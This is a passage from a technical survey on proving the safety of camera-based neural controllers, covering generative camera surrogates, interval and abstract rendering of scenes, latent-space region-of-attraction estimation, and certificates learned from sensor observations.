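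The two taxiing results already go beyond reach-avoid. Katz and colleagues obtained an invariant set by following the reachable cells until they stopped changing, and Vincent and Schwager started from an invariant set. Both systems have only two state variables and use 128-pixel images.

### How well the generator has to match the camera

Every proof in this section covers only images that the generator can produce. If the real camera takes any other image, the proof doesn't cover what the policy does next. Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects their world model to the camera it replaces, and Geng and colleagues acknowledge the same about theirs.

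Katz and colleagues measured the gap directly. For each training picture, they used a verifier to find the most similar picture that the generator could produce for the same state. Even in the worst match, the only difference was a slight change in the angle of the runway's edge line. The same test identified the generator that had left out the centreline dashes. But the test uses only training pictures, so it can't detect anything missing from them, which here means everything outside one 200-metre stretch. Chakraborty and Bansal used a different network and pictures taken directly from the simulator, and found that the set of safe starting states depended critically on how far along the runway the airplane began.

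Akinwande and colleagues compared several surrogate cameras on pictures they had not used to train their world models. The table shows each surrogate's typical error per pixel, as a fraction of the range from black to white, and a score for how well it preserves the structure of the scene, where 1 is perfect.

| Benchmark | Surrogate camera | Pixel error | Structure score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | GAN (simplified) | 0.041 | 0.849 |
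| Taxiing | World model | 0.032 | 0.904 |
| Braking, greyscale | GAN | 0.186 | 0.449 |
| Braking, greyscale | World model | 0.167 | 0.713 |
| Braking, colour | GAN | 0.191 | 0.489 |
| Braking, colour | World model | 0.118 | 0.823 |

The only complete braking result concerns the surrogate camera with the lowest structure score. It reproduces the average brightness of the scene but loses most of the detail. (The comparison in colour slightly favours the world model, which received the height of the sun for each picture, while the GAN's latent variables stayed at the centre of their range.)

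It is possible to object that these scores measure the wrong thing. A picture can have the wrong sky and still make the policy brake at the right moment, and for the closed loop only the action matters. Geng and colleagues therefore train their world model on two errors at once, the difference between the pictures and the difference between the policy's actions on them. A weight λ sets the importance of the second. For a car that has to get out of a valley, they found:

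| Weight λ | Squared pixel error | Action error | Deviation from the real run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0023 | 0.249 | 3.07% |
| 0.1 | 0.0027 | 0.020 | 0.11% |
| 1 | 0.0033 | 0.016 | 0.07% |
| 100 | 0.0143 | 0.013 | 0.06% |

Deviation is measured relative to the range of each state variable, against a "real" run that uses the simulator's own pictures. The model with the most accurate pictures had by far the least accurate runs. With λ = 100, the pictures were six times worse, but the car followed almost the same path as with the simulator's pictures. This is good evidence that pixel errors poorly predict how well a surrogate camera will work in the control loop. In the braking benchmark, even the best runs deviated by about 2 per cent.

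The argument also tells us what a formal link would have to look like. Suppose that in every state x and under all conditions ξ, some permitted z satisfies

|K(g(x, z)) − K(h(x, ξ))| ≤ ε

Then the real loop is the model with an extra disturbance of at most ε in the action. If the verifier adds ±ε to every range of actions, its proof covers the real loop. Unlike a comparison with a simple controller, this works for any policy because K appears on both sides.

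But h is in the inequality, so the missing formula for the camera is still a problem. The action errors in the table are averages over test pictures, while ε has to hold for the worst picture. If a runway marking caused the policy to err at a few positions, the average would barely change. A world model trained this way also matches the camera only for the policy used in training, so an engineer who changes the policy has to retrain the world model and measure its error again. Akinwande and colleagues avoid this by fitting their world model to the pictures alone, but their method doesn't control the error in the actions.

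## Bounding every image a known scene can produce

The camera map has a formula when we know the shape, position and colour of everything in view, because the rules of perspective then determine the image from any camera pose (position and orientation). A verifier can compute a lower and an upper bound on each pixel over a range of poses, then pass these bounds through the policy to get a range of actions. The proof covers every image of the scene as described, not only those a trained generator can produce.

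Bounding each pixel separately admits pictures that no camera could take, as with the pixel ranges for the pendulum. How much this matters depends on the size of the pose range and the kind of bound.

### A bright bar on a row of dark pixels

Take four pixels in a row, with brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A white bar two pixels wide starts at the left end and shifts to the right by s pixels, where s is somewhere between 0 and 2. If a pixel's brightness is the fraction of it that the bar covers, then

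p₁ = max(0, 1 − s),  p₂ = min(1, 2 − s),  p₃ = min(s, 1),  p₄ = max(0, s − 1)

The four values always add up to 2, the width of the bar. But each value can be anything from 0 to 1, so bounding them with separate intervals allows any total from 0 to 4. The intervals therefore include a row with no bar and a row with a bar twice as wide.

Linear bounds let the limits on each pixel depend on the shift:

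0 ≤ p₁ ≤ 1 − s/2

1 − s/2 ≤ p₂ ≤ 1

s/2 ≤ p₃ ≤ 1

0 ≤ p₄ ≤ s/2

Since s is the same number in all four lines, it cancels when we add them. The total must lie between 1 and 3, so the bar can no longer vanish or double in width.

Suppose a policy tries to centre the bar. Let e = s − 1 be the bar's offset from the centre. The policy computes m = (−1.5·p₁ − 0.5·p₂ + 0.5·p₃ + 1.5·p₄)/2, which equals e for every real picture, and moves the camera so that e(t+1) = e(t) − 0.5·m, so the real offset halves at each step. The interval bounds allow m to be anything from −1 to 1 whatever e is, so the next offset could be as large as 1.5. The linear bounds put m within 0.5 of e/2, so the next offset is within 0.25 of 0.75·e and can't exceed 1.

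| Bounds on the pixels | Total brightness | Next offset |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 2 | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| Intervals | 0 to 4 | −1.5 to 1.5 |
| Linear bounds | 1 to 3 | −1 to 1 |
| Intervals, range cut in two | 1 to 3 | −1 to 1 |
| Linear bounds, range cut in two | 2 | −0.5 to 0.5 |

Cutting the range at s = 1 makes the linear bounds exact, because each pixel's brightness is linear in s on each side of the cut. But the verifier must keep the bounds as functions of s until it has computed the next state. If it converts them to a plain range for m first, that range is again −1 to 1, and the next offset could again be 1.5.

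### A runway drawn by ReLU neurons

*NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022) models the camera as a neural network whose weights come from geometry instead of training. The scene is a runway, represented by its two edge lines, which are 40 metres apart and 3,000 metres long. The image has 16 by 16 pixels, and a pixel is white if one of the lines passes through it.

Perspective projection requires dividing by distance, which a ReLU network can't do exactly. The method therefore represents the aircraft's state by the image coordinates of a runway edge's two ends, plus one product term calculated from those coordinates. Whether the runway edge crosses a given side of a pixel then depends only on the signs of four expressions that are linear in the new coordinates. Checking this takes 68 neurons per pixel for each runway edge, or 34,816 for the whole image. The verifier receives this network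 joined to the policy, which has two layers of 128 neurons.

Santa Cruz and Shoukry state that the network reproduces the images of an ideal camera exactly. This can't be quite right, because the output of a ReLU network changes continuously, while a black-and-white pixel jumps between two values. An exact match would require a threshold at the network's output.

The verification divides the new coordinates into 4,096 cubes, each one pixel wide. It then finds how far the action can differ from the one at a cube's centre without making the aircraft unsafe, and uses a network verifier to check that the policy stays within this margin. The margin was 1.1 radians per second of pitch, which is generous for a landing aircraft. Testing each candidate value for the margin took between 2,000 and 7,000 seconds, and the network check took an average of 76 seconds per cube. At that rate, checking all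 4,096 cubes would take about 86 hours.

The verified property is weak and doesn't show that the aircraft lands. It only requires the aircraft to avoid one unsafe combination of distance, height and pitch over the next 20 steps, which is 50 metres of flight at ten steps per second and 25 metres per second.

*Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry, 2026) extends the camera model to any flat object made of polygons, such as a stop sign, and uses it to train a network that estimates the camera's pose with a proven limit on its error. The limit holds over a bounded set of poses from which the whole object is visible, but only if poses that produce the same image are close together and the real image differs from the ideal one in at most a limited number of pixels. In a test with an event camera, which records changes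 in brightness, the estimates of the pose relative to a traffic sign stayed within the limit.

### Interval images of a 3D scene

Computer graphics usually represents a scene as thousands of coloured triangles. Habeeb, D'Souza and colleagues (2024), in *Interval Image Abstraction for Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*, adapt the standard way of drawing such a scene so that it takes a region of camera positions and returns an interval for each colour channel of each pixel. They call the result an interval image and compute it as follows:

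1. For each triangle, divide the region into parts from which the triangle covers exactly the same pixels.
2. At each pixel, record the range of colours the triangle could give it and the range of its possible distances. Where the triangle might not cover the pixel, include the background at an infinite distance.
3. At each pixel, discard any triangle that is certainly behind another one, and combine the colours of the rest.

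Suppose a red triangle is 10 units away and a green one is 20. If the red triangle covers a pixel from every position in the region, the green one can't be visible there, so the pixel is exactly red. Near the red triangle's edge, a pixel might be red, green or the white of the background. Its interval in each colour channel is then 0 to 255, which allows every colour.

The closed loop in their tests is easier to analyse than most because the network chooses one of three directions and the vehicle moves that way at a fixed velocity until the next picture. The region of possible positions therefore moves without growing. If the interval image allows two directions, the verifier follows both, which adds a branch instead of enlarging the region. On average, the interval images ruled out about 36 per cent of the branches.

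When a branch hits an object, the verifier traces the colliding positions back to where the paths last split. It cuts them into smaller regions, which have tighter interval images, and uses an exact method if necessary. With enough time, it therefore returns either a proof or a real collision.

The tests used a quadcopter that follows a road and a warehouse robot that follows a yellow line. Each had to travel a given distance without colliding. The quadcopter's images were 49 by 49 pixels, and its starting positions usually filled a one-centimetre cube.

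| Scene | Edges in the scene | Distance | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings | 5,187 | 6.5 m | Safe | 48 minutes |
| Pine trees | 11,091 | 6.5 m | Safe | 64 minutes |
| Largest warehouse | 50,376 | 10.5 m | Safe | 36 hours |
| London street | 68,400 | 10.5 m | Safe | 82 hours |
| Pine trees | 11,091 | 25.5 m | Undecided | Stopped after 20 hours |

The tool proved 21 cases safe, found collisions in seven and left five undecided. An earlier exact method needed more than nine hours to find 22 regions with identical images in the buildings scene, while computing the interval image took three minutes. The safety results depend on the small size of the starting cubes. In one simple scene, the quadcopter was safe when it started in the usual cube, but the tool found a collision when the cube was three centimetres wide.

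The camera always points in the same direction, so the method doesn't cover a vehicle that turns. Habeeb and colleagues leave orientation and moving objects to future work.

### Rotating the parts of a picture

For machines such as the pendulum, the picture consists of a few rigid parts on a fixed background. In *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) cut out each part and describe how it moves as the state changes. In a two-link arm, for example, the upper link rotates about a fixed point, while the lower link rotates by its own angle and shifts with the end of the upper one.

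An existing tool computes linear lower and upper bounds on every pixel of each moving part, as functions of its rotation and shift. It also bounds the part's mask α, which is 1 where the part covers a pixel and 0 where it doesn't. For a background Y₀ and a single part Y₁, the complete picture is

Y = (1 − α)·Y₀ + α·Y₁

When there are several parts, each also hides those behind it, which adds more products of masks. A second tool bounds these products, then the policy and the equations of motion. Repeating the calculation gives, for each step, a set that contains every state the machine could reach.

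They tested this on a pendulum, a pole on a cart and the two-link arm, with policies trained by reinforcement learning. Bounding the 100 by 100 pixel colour image took 4.3 seconds for the pendulum, 17.3 for the cart and 26.2 for the arm. At 25 by 25 pixels, each took under five seconds. The reachable sets stayed useful for several steps and then became loose, especially for the angle of the arm's lower link. The sets also tended to be looser at higher resolutions, but each resolution had its own policy, which may explain part of the difference.

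These experiments computed reachable sets but did not prove that the machines reach a goal. The sets are loose partly because the published algorithm turns the bounds on the action into a plain range before it applies the equations of motion, the same step that lost the advantage of linear bounds in the bar example. Estornell and colleagues expect better results from cutting the starting set into pieces or analysing several steps at once.

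### Scenes made of soft blobs

Someone has to model a scene made of triangles or cut-outs, but a Gaussian-splat scene is built from photographs. It consists of many thousands of soft, coloured blobs, called splats, each with its own position, shape and opacity. *Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) computes linear bounds on the pictures of such a scene over a range of camera poses, including rotations.

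To colour a pixel, the renderer computes the opacity aᵢ of each splat at that pixel, sorts the splats by distance, and blends them from front to back. A splat with colour cᵢ contributes aᵢ·cᵢ, multiplied by 1 − aⱼ for every splat j in front of it.

Sorting causes trouble when the distances are uncertain. Ji, Li and colleagues (2025), in a later paper also called *Abstract Rendering*, give an example with two white splats of opacity 0.8 and 0.5. The first is at distance x and the second at x + 1, with x between −1 and 1. The first is always in front, so the brightness is 0.8 + 0.2·0.5 = 0.9. But a verifier that bounds the distances separately gets −1 to 1 and 0 to 2. These ranges overlap, so it concludes that either splat could be in front. It then assigns an opacity between 0.5 and 0.8 to both places in the order:

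- The lower bound is 0.5 + 0.2·0.5 = 0.6.
- The upper bound is 0.8 + 0.5·0.8 = 1.2, which is brighter than white.

The upper bound uses the more opaque splat twice, once in front and once behind.

The solution is to compare the splats in pairs instead of sorting them:

colour = Σᵢ aᵢ·cᵢ·Πⱼ (1 − aⱼ·[dᵢ > dⱼ])

Here dᵢ is the distance of splat i, and the bracket is 1 if splat j is in front of splat i and 0 otherwise. The formula gives the same colour as sorting, but each splat appears exactly once in the sum. The verifier also bounds the difference dᵢ − dⱼ directly. In the example this difference is always 1 or −1, so the result is exactly 0.9. In a scene with three splats, the upper bound on one pixel's red value fell from 0.653 to 0.575, and the highest value in random samples was 0.574.

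If the order can change within the range of poses, comparing pairs doesn't help by itself. Treating the two comparisons in the example as independent would give 0.5 to 1.3, which is wider than before. The verifier then has to split the range of poses into pieces until the order is fixed in most of them. Comparing every pair also takes a lot of computation, because 100,000 splats form about five billion pairs. The program therefore processes the image in small tiles and the splats in batches.

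Long, thin splats cause a separate problem. Computing a splat's opacity requires inverting a matrix that describes its shape, and for a thin splat this matrix is close to having no inverse. In one case, uncertainty of just over 1 per cent in the matrix's entries let an entry of the inverse range from 38 to 52. Li and colleagues reduced this effect by using a series expansion for the inverse and retraining the scene with a penalty on thin splats.

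In a scene with pine trees, bounding all 72 by 72 pixel images from a 10-metre range of camera positions took 82 minutes, with the range cut into 200 pieces. The average gap between the lower and upper colours was 0.41, on a scale where black and white are 1.73 apart. The gap in sampled images was 0.18. On scenes from the interval-image study, the splat method was about 2 to 14 times as fast, but its average gap was larger in seven of eight comparisons and equal in the eighth.

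Ji and colleagues also applied the method to neural radiance fields (NeRFs), which store a scene in a network that gives the colour and opacity at each point in space. A NeRF renderer samples points along each line of sight in a fixed order, so it needs no sorting step, and the bounds were usually tighter. They also passed the bounds through image networks. In the table, "certified" is the share of small pose ranges in which a proof succeeded, and "correct" is the share in which the network was right on sampled images. Position estimates had to be within 20 per cent of the true value.

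| Task | Scene type | Camera movement | Certified | Correct | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise an airplane | Splats | Full circle at 40 m | 74.5% | 96.0% | 19 hours |
| Recognise a truck | Splats | Full circle at 4 m | 31.9% | 71.8% | 16 hours |
| Estimate position relative to an airplane | Splats | 6 m | 23.3% | 52.4% | 6 hours |
| Estimate position relative to a truck | NeRF | 2 m | 70.0% | 75.1% | 53 minutes |

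The full circle consisted of 62,832 pieces. At 40 metres, each piece is an arc of only 4 millimetres.

No controller acts on the results in these experiments. Ji and colleagues call this an open-loop pipeline in their slides and leave control to future work. The proofs also assume that the reconstructed scene is accurate, but in the splat version of the airport scene, rendered pixels typically differed from the original picture by about 11 per cent of the brightness range.

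### From one step to convergence

Bounds that become loose after several steps can still support a convergence proof, because a Lyapunov argument only requires bounds over one step. The branch-and-bound check for Lyapunov functions would work here if the verifier bounded the images for each cell of states and then the actions, preferably as linear functions of the state. Near the equilibrium, the bounds are too loose to show that the Lyapunov function V decreases, so the proof also requires a small set that the loop can't leave.

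The bar example shows how this works. Divide the offsets from −1 to 1 into cells of width w, with a cell boundary at 0. Within a cell, plain pixel intervals put m within w of the true offset e, so

|e(t+1)| ≤ 0.5·|e(t)| + 0.5·w

V = e² therefore falls whenever |e| is greater than w. With twenty cells of width 0.1, even plain intervals are enough to prove that the bar converges to within 0.1 of the centre. Linear bounds are exact in these cells, so they can be used to prove convergence to the centre itself. With a real digital camera, the proof would again show convergence only to a small set around the centre.

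The computation time depends mainly on how many state variables affect the image. Only the angle affects the pendulum's image, so a verifier could bound the image once for each range of angles and reuse the result for every speed. At 4.3 seconds per image, a thousand ranges would take 72 minutes. The two-link arm has two angles, and a hundred ranges of each would take about 73 hours. A free-flying camera in a splat scene has six pose variables, and ten ranges of each make a million combinations. One airport view took 20 minutes, and at that rate a million combinations would take 38 years.

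The convergence claim also has to fit how the machine moves. The road-following quadcopter never stops, so it has no equilibrium position. It can steer in only three directions, so a proof could at most show that it converges to a narrow band around the road's centre.

If the loop has a separate perception network, the pose-error limit proven by Santa Cruz and colleagues could replace the sampled error bounds in the convergence proofs for such loops. This would remove the proofs' main statistical assumption. An engineer would still have to show that real pictures of the sign or runway contain no more than the permitted number of wrong pixels.

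## Estimating the region of attraction in a compressed space learned from images

Sometimes an engineer has only recordings of the machine running under its controller, without equations of motion or a model of the scene. We can compress the images to two or three numbers, learn how those numbers change over time, and analyse this small system in place of the real one. *MORALS* (Vieira, Sivaramakrishnan et al., 2023) developed the method for recordings of a robot's full state, and *V-MORALS* (Aladin, Balasubramanian et al., 2026) extended it to images. Neither version uses the controller itself, so the controller can be an end-to-end policy of any size.

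### From image sequences to points in a small box

The training data for V-MORALS are image sequences of complete runs, each labelled as a success or a failure. For a humanoid robot, success means that it ends up standing. The method prepares the small system as follows:

1. Turn each image into a mask, which is 1 where the machine is and 0 elsewhere. This removes lighting and texture.
2. Group several consecutive masks, because a single one doesn't show speed. An encoder network compresses each group to a point z in the latent space, a square or cube whose coordinates run from −1 to 1.
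3. Train a second network, g, to predict the point for the next group, which starts one frame later.

A third network, the decoder, turns points back into masks. Training penalises errors in the reconstructed masks, in the predicted points, and in the masks decoded from those predictions. A fourth loss term pulls together points from runs with the same outcome and pushes apart points from successful and failed runs.

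### Reading attractors off a graph of cells

The next step divides the latent space into a grid of cells and keeps only those that contain encoded training data, plus their immediate neighbours. Each remaining cell becomes a node in a graph, and an arrow from one cell to another means that g may take some point in the first to the second.

Vieira and colleagues explain the graph with a system that includes the equation x(t+1) = arctan(4·x(t)). Let us apply it to the interval from −3 to 3, divided into five cells:

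| Cell | Values of x | Values after one step | Arrows to |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3 to −1.8 | −1.49 to −1.43 | B |
| B | −1.8 to −0.6 | −1.43 to −1.18 | B |
| C | −0.6 to 0.6 | −1.18 to 1.18 | B, C, D |
| D | 0.6 to 1.8 | 1.18 to 1.43 | D |
| E | 1.8 to 3 | 1.43 to 1.49 | D |

A strongly connected component is a largest possible group of cells in which you can get from any cell to any other by following the arrows. In this graph, each cell is a component by itself. If B also had an arrow to A, the two would form a single component.

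The system can remain in B, C or D, which have arrows to themselves, but it leaves A and E for good after one step. The Morse graph keeps only the components in which the system can remain, and shows which lead to which. Here, C is at the top, with arrows down to B and D. Neither B nor D has an arrow to another component, so each contains an attractor, a set in which the system settles. The actual attractors are the points −1.39 and 1.39.

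Every path from A or B ends in B, so these two cells form the region of attraction for the left attractor. D and E form the region for the right one. C stays undecided because its arrows lead to both attractors. It contains negative starting points, which go left, and positive ones, which go right, but the arrows don't distinguish between points in the same cell. Smaller cells reduce the undecided part.

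For a real network, we can't compute where g sends every point in a cell, so we compute where it sends the corners and draw a ball around each result. If g stretches distances by at most a factor L and the diagonal of a cell is d, every point in the cell is within d/2 of a corner, so balls of radius L·d/2 contain every point g can send the cell to. In the example, L is 4 and the radius is 2.4, which is so large that all five cells merge into one component and we learn nothing from the graph. With 60 cells of width 0.1, the radius is 0.2. The two attractors reappear, and only starting points within 0.2 of zero remain undecided.

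For a pendulum with a known state, Vieira and colleagues report that a Morse graph recovered 97 per cent of the true region of attraction from 120,000 simulation steps. A learned Lyapunov function recovered 98 per cent but needed 667 million steps. A grid over the 67 state variables of their humanoid would be infeasible, so they compress the state to two or three numbers.

### How well the regions predict success

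Aladin and colleagues tested V-MORALS on simulated runs held out from training. They took the attractor containing the final points of successful runs as the success region, and checked whether each new start led there. Precision (P) is the share of starts assigned to the success region that succeeded. Recall (R) is the share of successful starts that the method assigned to it. The F-score combines them as 2·P·R/(P + R). In the table, the acrobot is a two-link pendulum that has to swing up, and the last column gives the results of Vieira and colleagues with the full state.

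| Task | F-score, 2 numbers | F-score, 3 numbers | Precision, 3 numbers | Recall, 3 numbers | F-score from the state, 2 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.56 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.89 |
| Cart-pole, state-based controller | 0.29 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Cart-pole, image-based controller | 0.24 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.73 | – |
| Acrobot, image-based controller | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.70 | – |
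| Humanoid | 0.54 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.91 |

Two numbers are clearly too few to encode an image. On the cart-pole with a state-based controller, precision was 0.29, so the controller failed from 71 per cent of the starting states in the predicted success region. With three numbers, the method matched the F-score that the state-based version reached with two.

For a region of attraction, precision matters more than the F-score, because including a start that fails is worse than leaving out one that succeeds. For the humanoid, with three numbers, the state-based version had an F-score of 0.94 and the image-based version 0.84. But Vieira and colleagues explain that the state-based version assigned every valid start to the success region. Since between 80 and 90 per cent of the humanoid's starts succeed, this gives a high F-score without identifying any failures. The image-based version missed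 about a quarter of the successes but included no failures among the held-out runs, so it is the more useful estimate.

The results depend heavily on clean images. When Aladin and colleagues added random noise to the humanoid images and retrained the networks on them, the F-scores fell to 0.26 with two numbers and 0.30 with three. Because the networks had trained on noisy images, unfamiliarity with noise can't explain the drop. They attribute it to the decoder, which couldn't reconstruct noisy images. The graph doesn't use the decoder, so the decoder's errors must have impaired the encoder or g during training. All the tests used simulated images, and with a real camera, finding the mask would itself be a perception problem.

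### The claim of a formal guarantee

In validation by Aladin and colleagues, three per cent of the acrobot starts in the success region failed. This contradicts their claim that the regions provide "a formal guarantee on the long-term outcome" for any starting state in them. Even a precision of 1.00 is only a statistical result, like a batch of runs without failures.

The graph could still give a guarantee about the learned network g, but only if the balls are large enough. Following corners is sound when L is a proven upper bound on how much g stretches distances. Aladin and colleagues give neither a value for L nor a proof, and Vieira and colleagues treat L partly as a setting to adjust. Doubling L on the humanoid reduced recall from 0.91 to 0.56 and raised precision only from 0.91 to 0.92.

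A proven L might be too large to use. Each arrow in V-MORALS covers 12 steps of g. If one step can stretch distances by a factor of 1.5, twelve can stretch them by a factor of up to 130. On a grid of 64 by 64 cells, the balls would then have a radius of 2.9, more than the diagonal of the latent square. The training term that pushes successes and failures apart may make this worse, since two nearly identical images near the boundary can come from runs with different outcomes.

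Aladin and colleagues define an attractor's region as every cell that has a path to it. In the five-cell example, C has a path to both attractors, so it would belong to both regions. A guarantee needs the stricter definition in *Topological Dynamics via Learned Hybrid Systems* (2025), which includes a cell only if everything reachable from it must end up in the attractor's part of the graph. V-MORALS also discards cells far from the training data, so its graph can't represent a predicted move into one of them.

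Some of the choices rely on knowing the answer in advance. Aladin and colleagues chose 12 steps because fewer steps didn't give a readable graph with few attractors. Vieira and colleagues restarted any training run that produced fewer than two attractors. These choices are reasonable when we know a task has two outcomes and want to predict which will occur, but they make the graph poor evidence for the number of attractors. Vieira and colleagues are more careful about their claim, and say that their estimate of the region is not conservative.

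### Carrying a latent proof over to the real machine

If we proved something about g, we would need to know how far g is from the machine's real dynamics to transfer the result to the machine. Let E(x) be the point that the camera and encoder assign to state x, and let F be the real closed-loop map. Then g should send E(x) to E(F(x)), and the model error at x is |g(E(x)) − E(F(x))|.

Bailon, Gameiro and colleagues, who include some of the developers of MORALS, prove a simple transfer result in *Characterizing High-dimensional Dynamics by Combinatorial-Topological Methods on a Latent Space* (2026). The result concerns a set N in the latent space that g maps strictly inside itself. The tolerance of N is how far the predicted points could move in any direction without any of them leaving N. In the five-cell example, g maps D, which runs from 0.6 to 1.8, to the range from 1.18 to 1.43. The nearer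 edge is 0.37 away, so the tolerance is 0.37. If the largest model error over all states with E(x) in N is below the tolerance, then E(F(x)) is also in N, so a machine that starts in this set of states never leaves it. They also prove that the set contains an attractor of the real system. Their theorem assumes that E is continuous, which isn't true with a digital camera, but the argument that the machine stays in the set doesn't need this assumption.

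Bailon and colleagues say their condition is intractable to validate in practice, so they measured the error on samples instead, using systems from population biology and physics that didn't involve images. In a model of a coral population with 13 age classes, the sampled errors exceeded the tolerance for both attractors, although the graph agreed with earlier simulations. But in a smaller population model, the graph contained a third attractor that didn't appear when they analysed the original equations directly. The model error was much larger than the cells, so the graph was resolving details too fine for g to get right. Doubling the width of the cells in one direction removed the extra attractor.

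The largest example was a simulation of a material separating into two phases, with each state described by 64 numbers before compression. With three latent numbers, the method predicted the wrong final state for only 0.07 per cent of starting states, but left 40 per cent undecided. Leaving some starting states undecided is a better way to use such a graph than forcing a prediction for every one.

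A Lyapunov function gives a more precise result. Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, assume three things:

- V falls by a fixed fraction at each step of the latent model, so V(g(z)) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(z).
- V changes by at most L_V times the distance between two latent points.
- The model error is at most γ for every state in the region considered.

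The real machine then satisfies

V(E(x(t+1))) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(E(x(t))) + L_V·γ

As long as the machine stays in the region where the assumptions hold, V(E(x)) falls towards L_V·γ/κ. This result has the same form as the convergence result for a bounded perception error.

Lutkus and colleagues applied the result to a cart-pole with four state variables, compressed to two numbers. They estimated L_V = 25.6, γ = 0.0183 and κ = 0.15, which gives a limit of about 3.1. The largest usable level of V was 6.71. If the estimates are right, trajectories that start below that level converge to states with V below 3.1. If γ were 0.039, about twice the estimate, the two levels would coincide and the result would not show convergence to a smaller region. In simulation, the cart-pole converged to the goal itself, and from a larger set of starts than the theorem covers. Lutkus and colleagues note that their numerical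 checks don't rigorously verify stability. Their encoder received the true state, and they leave control from images to future work.

### Different states with the same latent point

A continuous encoder E with fewer outputs than there are state variables must map some different states to the same point. So even with a perfect latent model, if E(x) converges to the goal's encoding, that doesn't mean the state x converges to the goal.

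In *Latent Safety Filters*, Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026) describe a cart-pole whose encoder keeps only the pole's angle and angular speed. Without friction, the pole's acceleration depends on these two numbers and the force applied to the cart, but not on the cart's position, so a latent model can predict the pole's motion without error. They simulated two runs in which the pole started at the same angle. The cart started at rest in the middle of the track in the first run, and 1.5 metres away, moving at 0.5 metres per second, in the second. The first cart ran off one end of the track after 9 seconds and the second ran off the other end after 1.8 seconds, but the latent points and actions were identical throughout, so no alarm that receives only those could distinguish the runs.

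The encoder can leave out part of the state without harm if that part settles by itself. Mootz and colleagues prove that when this hidden part contracts, a latent safety certificate still holds with a finite margin. If the hidden part is unstable and safety keeps worsening as it grows, there may be no valid certificate. *HALO* (2026) gives a similar condition for stability. A latent proof covers the states on an invariant surface, and the machine must also converge to that surface fast enough.

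A small model error doesn't show whether states with the same latent point are similarly safe. Mootz and colleagues trained 60 encoders for the cart-pole, half of them with an extra requirement that the cart's position be recoverable from the latent point. The average model error was 1.29 with the requirement and 0.96 without it, so a lower error didn't identify the better encoders. They also scored safety from 1 at the centre of the track to 0 at its end, and estimated how much it can vary among states with the same latent point. The median variation was 0.03 with the requirement and 0.80 without. The resulting bound left a usable safe region for 29 of the 30 encoders with the requirement, and for none of the 29 others that they could evaluate. Nearly all the carts stayed on the track in both groups, so the groups differ in what one can hope to prove about safety.

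Training can also discourage this loss of information more generally. *Learning Stabilizing Latent Feedback Controllers via Multi-Step Backward Losses* (2026) decodes the predicted latent points into states over several steps and penalises the difference from the true states. But both this penalty and the extra requirement of Mootz and colleagues need recordings of the true state. V-MORALS has only masks to reconstruct, so anything the masks don't show can disappear without increasing its training error.

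For a camera loop, the bound γ is the hardest part to establish because it involves the real dynamics and the real camera map, both of which V-MORALS assumes are unknown. From recordings alone, we can at best bound the error statistically for new runs from the same distribution. If we had equations of motion and a surrogate camera or scene model, a verifier could bound the error over small boxes of states. But it would then have to cover all the original state variables, which compression was supposed to avoid.

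### Certificates that take the observation as input

Another option is to skip the latent model and learn a Lyapunov function of the observation itself. If o(x) is what the sensor measures in state x, we look for a V such that in every state some action achieves

V(o(f(x, u))) ≤ α·V(o(x))

for a fixed α below 1. V(o(x)) is then a function of the state like any other Lyapunov function, but the controller doesn't have to know the state to evaluate it. The observation has to contain enough information, though, so a camera-based version would need several images or some other memory to capture speed.

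*Learning Safe, Generalizable Perception-based Hybrid Control with Certificates* (Dawson, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2022) applies this idea in LOCUS, a controller for a wheeled robot among unknown obstacles. The robot has a Lidar, a laser scanner that measures the distance to the nearest surface in many directions. One network uses the scan to compute a barrier function, which keeps the robot away from obstacles. Another computes V from only the distance and direction to the goal. If the robot can't satisfy the conditions on both functions, it explores along the edge of the obstacle until V is lower than it was where the robot got stuck. Dawson and colleagues prove that the robot reaches its goal if a safe path exists and both functions meet their conditions everywhere.

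Training only reduces violations of those conditions at sampled states. Afterwards, Dawson and colleagues tested the barrier condition at 100,000 random states and found a permitted action at every one. By the formula for clean runs, this gives 95 per cent confidence that the condition fails in at most 0.003 per cent of states. They acknowledge that the test "falls short of a formal proof", and they report no such test for the Lyapunov condition, on which convergence depends. Before choosing an action, the controller also has to predict the next scan, which it does by shifting and rotating the current one. This misses any surface about to come into view.

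In 500 simulated environments, the robot never collided, and it reached the goal within 10 seconds in 93.2 per cent of them. The controller also worked on a real robot, even when someone threw an obstacle into its path. These results are good evidence for the controller, but the theorem adds little to that evidence until someone verifies its conditions.

Later work has improved on parts of this. *ORN-CBF* (Derajić, Bernhard and Hönig, 2025) constructs a learned barrier function whose predicted safe set never overlaps with an obstacle the robot has observed. This doesn't prove that the robot can stay inside the set, and the paper still lists the lack of rigorous guarantees among the open problems of learned barrier functions.

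Extending LOCUS to cameras is difficult because of the prediction step. Lidar points have known positions, so the controller can compute where they will be after a small movement. A camera image doesn't record how far away things are, and moving the camera can reveal things the last image didn't show. Dawson and colleagues suggest using a learned image generator for this step, which would raise again the question of how closely generated images match real ones.

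## Checking that the result holds for the real camera

A reviewer can check the mathematical claim in a camera loop's certificate by running the verifier again. The certificate also depends on the real camera producing only images that the proof covers, and checking this requires measurements.

### Six assumptions about the images

A reviewer should find these assumptions written down, each with a number or a range:

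| Assumption | What happens in the loop when it fails |
|---|---|
| The scene is static | The policy mistakes a moving shadow or vehicle for its own movement and steers after it |
| The light stays within a stated range | Errors grow, and the machine settles further off or leaves its certified region |
| The camera is calibrated | The machine settles calmly in the wrong place |
| The delay from image to action is known | The machine overshoots and oscillates |
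| Images arrive at a fixed rate | The policy misjudges speed, so it brakes too hard or not at all |
| Nothing blocks the view | The machine fails from the outermost starting states first |

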